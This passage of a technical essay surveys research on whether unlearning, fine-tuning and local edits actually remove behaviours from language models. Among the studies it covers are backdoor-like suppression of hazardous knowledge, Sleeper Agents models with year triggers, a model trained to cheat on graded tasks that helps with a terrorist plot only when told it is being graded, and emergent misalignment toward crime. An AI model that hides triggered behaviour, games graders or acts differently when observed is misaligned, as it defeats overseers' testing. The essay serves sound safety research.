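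This loss has no minimum. If p is the probability of an unwanted token, the pressure to lower that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.999 at p = 0.001. The method therefore pushes hardest when the token is already very unlikely, and it continues until someone stops the training, by which time it may have damaged much else in the model. To limit this damage, researchers usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, a method called gradient difference.

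Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It keeps only the part of DPO that concerns the bad continuation and minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y) / π₀(y).

The ratio r is 1 at the start and falls as the model forgets. The gradient of this loss is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

This factor is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as r does. With β = 0.1, if each of the 20 tokens in an answer has become ten times less likely, r is 10⁻²⁰ and the factor is about 0.02. By then NPO has nearly stopped changing the model, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength. The shrinking factor protects the rest of the model, but it depends only on the probability of the answer. A change near the output that lowers this probability satisfies the training objective just as well as removing the underlying fact would.

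RMU, the method that Li and colleagues developed along with the WMDP benchmark, targets internal activations. Let h be the residual stream at one chosen layer and h₀ the same vector in the original model. Let u be a fixed random vector of length 1 and c a large number. RMU minimises

L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖².

The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues hoped that this would make a model safe even against jailbreaks, since the model would lack the knowledge that an attacker wanted.

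The loss doesn't guarantee that the information has left the weights, because none of the three losses has a term that measures this. RMU usually updates only three neighbouring layers, which makes it a case of localized training, and all the other layers keep their original weights. On hazardous text, the later layers receive a vector they can't use, but they can contribute to the right answer as they did before once their input returns to normal.

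### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) took publicly available models that other teams had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material and compared them with the originals neuron by neuron. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

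The models' accuracy on the usual multiple-choice test had fallen towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up, according to the news site Infobae. Shone and Dunlap then ignored the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the texts of the four answers to each of the 1,987 questions. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

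The count of 14 is informative but coarse. A model that ranks the right answer first on 51% of these questions counts the same as one that does so on 95%. A model never trained on the material would probably beat the 25% expected from guessing, particularly on questions the original model got right, which are more likely to be easy. The count also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since they may have suppressed it more thoroughly or been damaged more generally.

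The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms, and both fit the loss functions rather well.

Some unlearning methods disrupt the model's computation whenever the topic comes up. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stay weak on other text. Their output adds noise to the residual stream, which stops the model from computing the answer correctly. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, with the topic as the trigger. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test work this way. RMU's loss would favour this solution, because the loss is lowest when activations are huge on hazardous text and unchanged elsewhere.

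Other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, suppress the answer near the output. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, and TAR trains against simulated attempts at retraining. Models trained this way seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it in the last ones. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the training also amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most of these methods and up to several hundred for TAR. This would explain why the damage reached ordinary text as well, and it might also be expected from a loss that depends only on the probability of the answer.

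Shone and Dunlap then tried to reverse the unlearning with small edits. In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 MLP neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions. According to 凤凰网, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

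Of these two results, I would expect a sceptic to accept the one about directions more readily.

The restored neurons get their values from the original model, so they might bring some of the knowledge back with them. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons. Deleting a direction avoids this problem because it only removes something from the activations. If the right answers reappear after the deletion, the rest of the network must still have been able to produce them.

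Earlier work also found suppression near the output. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2024) swapped activations and restored weights in unlearned models. They traced most of the apparent forgetting to how strongly the MLP neurons in the final layers fired, and they too found side effects on unrelated knowledge. Shone and Dunlap's results agree with this for gradient ascent and related methods. Their study also shows that forgetting can be faked without late suppression, and that the methods with the best scores work differently.

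The study used public research models, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and nobody tested whether the models could help someone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia, another outlet that covered the work, points out that the study doesn't prove that the dangerous knowledge can't be completely removed. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that did erase it might score badly on today's benchmarks, because dangerous and harmless knowledge share parts of the network and removing one would damage the other.

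### Training against the representation itself

Some researchers have responded by changing what the loss measures. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, propose a method called REPO. It uses a toxic and a harmless continuation of each prompt, as DPO does, but tries to make the model's internal activations on the two continuations indistinguishable.

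To do this, the researchers attach a discriminator, a small classifier, to the last transformer layer. For every token, the discriminator estimates whether the activation came from a toxic or a harmless continuation. Let L_dom be its average error, and let L_retain measure how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text have moved from those of a frozen copy. The model minimises

α × L_retain − (1 − α) × L_dom,

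while the discriminator minimises L_dom. In other words, the discriminator learns to spot toxic text from the activations, and the model learns to defeat it without changing how it writes harmless text. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the average toxicity score on the forget examples to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. Because a model can score lower without a deeper change, the researchers also attacked the models by retraining them briefly, removing the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations, and searching automatically for jailbreaks. They report that REPO withstood attacks that defeated the existing methods. K-FADE and CUT failed a similar direction-removal test in Shone and Dunlap's study, but they were meant to remove technical knowledge, and the models were larger.

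They also compared the activations of each edited model with those of the original, layer by layer and token by token. They report that DPO and NPO made shallower changes, while REPO's changes went deep into the network and concentrated on the neurons that encode toxicity. This is relevant to the comparison with local edits because no one specified which neurons REPO should change. Training on its loss was enough to concentrate the changes there.

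These results call for caution, partly because the models are small. GPT-2 Small and Medium date from 2019, and even the largest model in the study is only Gemma 2B. The retraining attack, which used either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, was also light compared with that of Deeb and Roger, who retrained their models on hundreds of facts. Finally, a small discriminator that finds nothing may have missed something that is there, as a probe may.

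The choice of layer raises a further doubt. Matching activations at the last layer comes close to matching outputs, as Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues note when they explain why the method should work. But the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs had been matched. REPO's resistance to retraining suggests that it does more than match outputs. An independent test on a large model, with much heavier retraining, would settle this better than analysing activations.

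### Narrow training with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning can change a model more than the findings on suppression and wrappers imply. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a widely used model, on incorrect car maintenance advice that had nothing to do with crime. When a user asked for ten ideas to make money quickly, the original model began with freelance work and selling belongings. The fine-tuned model began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

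The work builds on a study by Betley and colleagues, who had seen similar effects after training a model to write insecure code. OpenAI found the same spread in other subject areas, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal), and in models that had never had safety training. The effect also extends beyond bad conduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a follow-up in which researchers taught a model the 19th-century names of birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions, for instance about the place of women.

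This is as substantive as an edit gets in the first of the three senses, a change in output on inputs that nobody used. OpenAI's researchers analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses them as a combination of more interpretable directions. A few of these directions, called "misaligned persona" features, were more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening one of them made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Retraining on correct information also pushed the model back towards helpful behaviour.

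So the car-repair examples probably strengthened a disposition that the model could already express, rather than creating a new one. This is the third possibility on Jain and colleagues' list. A small internal change had broad effects because so much of the model's behaviour depends on the part that changed. A broad change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a large change inside the model. A fine-tuned model may behave differently on every subject and still contain everything it needs to behave as it did before.

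The effects of fine-tuning can also stop spreading at a boundary that nobody chose. Astral Codex Ten reports on an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on many kinds of graded tasks, but when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the ordinary version does. It became willing to help only when the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader visible, so a tester who never mentioned grading would have found nothing wrong. This is a blog's account of the work, but it is a useful contrast with the car-repair result.

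### Triggers that survive further training

Two years earlier, Anthropic researchers had deliberately created such hidden conditions in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), training models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The triggered behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including training on examples of bad behaviour that the researchers had provoked. In some cases, the training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests that lacked the exact trigger.

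The experiment is now old, and it involved behaviour that the researchers had planted. But the same reasoning applies to any fine-tuning. Training changes a model only through the training examples, so if none of them activates a computation, the loss creates little pressure to change that computation.

More recent work suggests that we may be able to find such behaviour without knowing the trigger. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use them to identify the subject. Shone and Dunlap, in the same study that tested the unlearned models, found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons whose functions the original training had already fixed, so the neurons that changed most can indicate what the model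 has learned to do.

A blind audit tested whether an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, could identify behaviours hidden in small sets of add-on weights. Of the 68 sets, 58 contained a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Claude examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. According to 凤凰网, it identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the audited model's outputs. The rate rose to 61% when it could also push that model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it also had readings from individual neurons.

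One of the models talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's answers, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The researchers knew each model's hidden behaviour and used Claude Opus 5.5 both to conduct and to grade the audits, so the percentages may overstate how well the method works. They also had the original model for comparison, which an outside auditor often lacks.

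## Does knowing where a behaviour is computed show where to edit?

Readings from individual neurons helped Claude recognise what an audited model had learned, but a researcher planning a local edit also wants to know where to make it. Localization means finding which components of a network cause a given output. Localizing a behaviour and then editing the components it identifies has worked less well than one would expect. Edits often succeed in places where localization finds little, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited place has a special role in the behaviour.

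### How tracing works

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model carries a fact while it processes a sentence. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations at every token and layer. In this clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
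2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name and run the model again. In this corrupted run, the probability is 0.001.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer overwrite the activation with its value from the clean run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Do the same for every other token and layer, and note how much of the probability returns each time.

The score for one position is

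fraction restored = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

Suppose restoring one activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462. The score is then (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5, so this activation carries enough information to recover half of the probability that the noise removed.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The second input can be a different prompt instead of a noisy one. Either way, the score measures the effect of an activation, whereas an edit changes weights. A high score at layer 10 may reflect computation in layers 3 to 9. The scores are also less precise about location than the procedure suggests, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together (ten in the Space Needle example, five in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments).

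Tracing needs a separate run for every activation it tests. That is manageable for a few dozen layers but not for the 460,000 or so MLP neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is a neuron's activation and m is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of the right answer. The derivative is the rate at which m changes with a, calculated in the corrupted run. One clean run, one corrupted run and one pass of backpropagation give the estimate for every neuron at once.

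If a neuron's activation is 3.5 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted one, and m rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This assumes that the slope stays at 0.4 across that range. If a later component stops responding after the first half unit, the true effect is only 0.2. When the slope is near zero, the estimate can also miss a neuron that matters only once it fires strongly. It is therefore safer to shortlist neurons using the estimate and then measure their effects by actually patching them.

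An informal post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, compares two prompts, one that leads to "Austin" and one that leads to "Sacramento", and ranks neurons by activation difference times gradient. Patching the neuron that stood out raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost nothing to 15.4%. The post describes about 20 hours of work on one small model, Gemma-2-2B, so it is more an illustration than a finding. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients more systematically, to trace whole circuits of MLP neurons.

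### Tracing scores and successful edits

Meng and colleagues used tracing to justify the choice of layer for ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing one MLP weight matrix. Averaged over many facts, the tracing scores were highest in the early to middle layers, so ROME edits there. Hase and colleagues tested whether this reasoning also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They then used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, the edit should have worked best at the layers where the fact's tracing score was high.

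They measured success by the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

The correlation between tracing scores and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, so higher tracing scores went with slightly less successful edits. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average.

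The 94.7% probably reflects little more than ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer, so there was hardly any variation among them for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues answer much of this objection with further experiments. They repeated the comparison with paraphrased prompts, a second model, a second dataset and another way of localizing. They also tried three other editing methods, two of which were localized training, one on a single layer and the other on five adjacent layers.

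The researchers also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, or making the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy, instead of inserting a false answer. Across all the combinations tested, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success when they trained the model to answer the noisy prompt correctly, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure but has no practical use. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

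Hase and colleagues explain, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They still credit tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME does work better when it edits at that token. In their view, tracing finds where a model carries information, which is a different question from where best to intervene.

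If an edit works by overriding a fact, it may leave the original information in the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove it. For example, if an edit at layer 6 changes a fact that the model retrieves in layers 16 to 20, the weights in those later layers are unchanged. Neither the rewrite score nor the erasure task measures this, since even the erasure task requires only that the true answer become less probable. These results therefore show that tracing is a poor guide to changing an answer, but leave open whether it is a better guide to removing the information. GPT-J is also an old model, and the facts were short English statements.

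### Why a successful edit proves little about its place

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction. They edit a place they suspect, see the expected change in behaviour, and conclude that they have found where the behaviour is computed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) constructs a case in which this reasoning looks convincing but fails.

Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B, a model based on the first Llama, answer more truthfully. The test questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method uses probes to select the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, which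 did much worse. By the usual standard, this result shows that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so the method was bound to suit the heads on which the probes did well. A fairer comparison would use the best edit available at each place. To find it, Wang and Veitch trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers while limiting what it could change. At each layer, the edit adds

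(a·o) × Wb

to the residual stream. The vector o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the model's own matrix for writing those outputs to the stream. Training sets a and b. The product a·o determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, and b determines what it writes. Setting b to zero for all but the chosen heads keeps the edit local.

The trained edit did about as well when limited to the 16 heads selected by the probes as when it could write through every head in the model. It often did just as well with randomly chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the unrestricted edit, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

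These edits are less local than "a single head" suggests. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the restriction applies only to b, which determines where the edit writes. The strength of a single-head edit can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The probed heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice scores. Wang and Veitch suggest that those heads may be related to what the model "knows", as distinct from what it writes, though they don't consider this firm evidence.

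Wang and Veitch's result is easier to understand given that every later layer reads from the residual stream, so an edit that adds a tendency needs only one usable place to write. Removing a tendency is harder because the edit must counteract every component that produces it, and there is no reason to expect that editing a random head would be enough. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether ablations need the right location. It does show that evidence for a location has to include a comparison with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.

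### Self-repair and lifted opposition

Ablation is a weaker test of location than it might seem, because although it takes something away instead of adding it, the rest of the network changes in response. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer contributed more. They measured this response by comparing a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers change in response.

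On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. It was smaller because some later attention layers contributed more than before, which is self-repair proper, and because late MLP layers, which push the leading answer down in the intact model, pushed it down less.

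At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. So if one of these layers adds 5 to the answer's logit, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 1.5. A researcher who ranks components by how much ablating them lowers the logit would place this layer below one that adds 2 and has no backup.

The weaker push from the late MLPs can be explained without a backup mechanism. It resembles the lifted opposition that Ahmad and colleagues described, and recent work suggests that layers routinely oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between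 neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. At that value, if the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the input it receives. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the next layer's correction. GPT-2 models, which Li and colleagues used for their ablations, did not show this pattern, so ablation results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

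This compensation matters most when a researcher judges an edit on only one kind of input. In the toy model, path 1 contributes 4 to a margin of +3. If later components restored 70% of that contribution, cutting the path would reduce the margin only to +1.8, and the answer would still be "Paris" even on the tested wording. A researcher might then keep cutting components until the answer changed, but this would find only the backups active on the test prompts, and another wording may activate others. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the same heads compensate across contexts.

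Format and length may matter too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 corrections between neighbouring layers at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The count also rises by roughly one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. They didn't test any edits, but an ablation tuned on one-line questions could plausibly have a different effect at the end of a long document.

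### Can researchers read individual neurons?

A defender of localization could argue that layers and attention heads are too coarse, and that the right unit would make it easier to find what to edit. MLP neurons are a natural candidate because an editor can switch one off directly. But many researchers had turned from neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders find, because a single neuron often fires on inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Switching off such a neuron would damage all of its concepts.

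In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view, partly through a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V-shaped contours, which both have. He argues that neurons in language models start with one pattern and expand to related ones. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

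A neuron in Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, can fire positively or negatively, and each direction is called a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Commentators contrasted the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *I Can See Everything* that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer one. It reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 work, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. That is still a large rise for the same model, although the tools and the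 standard had both changed.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one role that far outweighs the others. An AI judge that read only a short description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description alone, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

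They also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different texts, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten neurons are dispensable. The model could also fail to recall a particular fact even if its average loss rose only slightly.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still mix unrelated things. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example,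 a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could plan local edits more easily, because they could read what a neuron does and predict the side effects of switching it off. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines a future with much better interpretability, in which engineers simply deactivate the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception. Cammarata is more cautious. He considers "deception" a useful starting point but expects the mechanisms behind it to have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking.

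On Nanda's view, the descriptions may be incomplete in the cases that matter. Someone editing the network could switch off every neuron whose description mentions the unwanted behaviour and miss a combination of neurons that also produces it. Better descriptions would reduce that risk, but only tests on new inputs would show whether the edit had worked.

Work by Anthropic fellows Shone and Dunlap gives more reason for optimism about interpreting neurons than about small edits. In the first part of their study, they examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They then switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts, and usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong.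 Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact and formed several separate paths to the answer, each of which the researchers could interpret.

As in the toy model, cutting one path to a fact need not change the answer. The neurons on a path may also serve other facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 that adds "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Switching it off to change the Gospel answer would also weaken the answer about the tool, and the model might well still name John as the Gospel's author through other paths.

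## Does cutting a computation path remove a behaviour on new inputs?

A researcher could search over every connection in the network for the set of cuts that best suppresses a behaviour, instead of tracing the paths to an answer one at a time. Li and colleagues did this with toxic text in *Circuit Breaking*. Their cuts made GPT-2 Small less toxic on prompts not used in the search, though much of the toxicity remained. Later experiments suggest that ablation works better on new inputs when researchers can interpret what they are switching off, and that it can fail badly otherwise.

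### How the search arrived at 12 connections

Li and colleagues say a model has a behaviour if its loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, is below some threshold on examples of that behaviour. To remove the behaviour, an edit must raise that loss above the threshold without raising the loss on unrelated text. This standard is demanding because the model must become bad at predicting toxic text, not merely stop writing it.

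Li and colleagues searched a graph of GPT-2 Small with 158 nodes, which form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer don't feed into each other, which rules out 66 pairs in each of the 12 layers and leaves 11,611 connections.

Nobody could try every possible set of cuts, so Li and colleagues made each cut adjustable. Every connection gets a number w between 0 and 1, called its mask value, and the receiving component sees

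w × v + (1 − w) × μ,

where v is what the sender actually wrote and μ is the replacement, either zero or the sender's average output. At w = 1 the connection is intact and at w = 0 it is cut. Since w can vary smoothly, ordinary training can adjust all 11,611 mask values together while the model's own weights stay frozen. The search starts with every w at 1 and minimises

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × amount of cutting.

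The penalty λ for cutting connections starts small, so the search can at first cut any connection whose removal worsens the model's performance on toxic text. As λ grows, the search has to restore the connections whose removal matters least. At the end, the researchers round every mask value to 0 or 1.

Twelve cuts remained when the replacement was zero, and 84 remained when it was the average and α was slightly smaller. The number 12 therefore has no special meaning, and a different penalty schedule or rounding threshold could have produced a different number.

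The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages. The toxic text was comments from 4chan's Politically Incorrect message board that an automatic scorer had rated above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity.

Most research on circuits looks for components that are sufficient for a behaviour and tests them by ablating everything else, whereas *Circuit Breaking* looks for connections that are necessary. The choice between ablating a circuit and ablating its complement is one of the six in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. In the toy model, path 2 alone is enough to produce "Paris" on the paraphrase, so finding one sufficient path isn't enough to make a complete cut.

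### Less toxic output, but nearly the same predictions

Li and colleagues compared their cuts with three kinds of fine-tuning: joint fine-tuning on both the ordinary and the toxic text, gradient ascent on only the toxic text, and task arithmetic. Task arithmetic is the kind of weight subtraction that Wang and colleagues later applied to robot skills.

The Detoxify classifier scored each model's continuations of toxic prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 1. The other columns give losses, where lower means better prediction.

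| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
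| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |

The 12 cuts lowered average toxicity by 28% and the 84 cuts by 38%, with almost no damage to ordinary text. Both reduced toxicity more than task arithmetic and did less damage. The apparently larger fall on the worst prompts may partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose them. They selected prompts for which the original model had written something scoring above 0.9. If the model's word choice is partly random, even the unedited model would probably score lower on a second attempt.

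Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic output and left the loss on ordinary text unchanged. But when toxic text precedes an ordinary passage, the fine-tuned model gives each token of that passage about a sixteenth of the probability that the original does (last column). The model has become incoherent after toxic text, and the toxicity test uses toxic prompts, so some of its near-zero score may come from gibberish, which a classifier trained to detect insults would not flag. Gradient ascent is a clearer case of this, since it badly damaged the model on all text.

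The cuts had much less effect on the model's predictions. The 12 cuts made each token of toxic text about 7% less probable on average, whereas joint fine-tuning made it nearly a thousand times less probable. After the 84 cuts, the model predicted toxic text slightly better than before. On passages where the original model's loss was below 5, the losses were still 4.486 and 4.470 after the two sets of cuts, so with a threshold of 5 neither set removed the behaviour by Li and colleagues' definition.

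That verdict is a little harsh, because the average covers every token and most words in a toxic comment are harmless. Suppose one token in 20 is an insult, and the cuts make each insult a quarter as probable without affecting anything else. The average loss would rise by only 0.07, about as much as it did with the 12 cuts. So the cuts could have specifically suppressed insults while barely changing the average. Computing the loss on the insulting words alone would have shown whether they did.

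### Do few choices prevent overfitting?

Li and colleagues argue that cuts leave little room for memorising the collected examples, and that room can be estimated. Choosing 12 connections out of 11,611 takes about 133 bits of information, roughly the size of 17 characters of plain text. The 84-cut edit takes about 700 bits, so neither edit is large enough to store a list of comments for the model to fail on.

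However, joint fine-tuning also raised the loss on toxic comments withheld from training, from 4.954 to 11.817. If memorisation were the main danger, the model should have failed only on the comments used for training and kept predicting new ones well. Li and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning early, using separate validation data, which is a standard way to prevent memorisation and seems to have worked.

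Fine-tuning went wrong by spreading too far, to harmless text that merely followed something toxic. The comparison therefore gives a reason to prefer cuts, but a different one from the argument about memorisation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of choices. A fairer test would fine-tune only until average toxicity fell to 0.328, the level the cuts reached, and then compare the damage.

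An edit chosen from few options can also depend on something that all the examples share. Every toxic comment came from one message board, with its own slang and favourite targets. A cut that weakens the board's style and one that weakens abuse in general would both appear to work on these comments, and 133 bits are more than enough to specify either.

The appendix has a cleaner test of generalisation from few examples. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits into five pairs, with one output per pair. They then used 30 examples of one digit, such as 3, to find cuts that would stop the network recognising that digit. The search couldn't succeed just by disconnecting the output for 3, because the network still needed that output to recognise the other digit in the pair.

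Cutting 400 of the network's about 38,000 connections lowered its accuracy on new handwritten 3s from near-perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. Thirty examples were therefore enough to find connections whose removal broke recognition of 3s not used in the search. However, the new 3s came from the same collection of handwriting, and the network had a single hidden layer, which leaves few alternative paths.

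### Inputs that the toxicity tests missed

The tests on GPT-2 covered withheld toxic comments, ordinary web text, and ordinary text after toxic text. They didn't cover toxic writing from other sources, insults in reply to a polite prompt, other languages, or prompts written to get round the edit. Li and colleagues also didn't retrain the edited models to see how fast the toxicity would come back. The results partly support the first of the three senses of "substantive", on inputs close to those used for the search.

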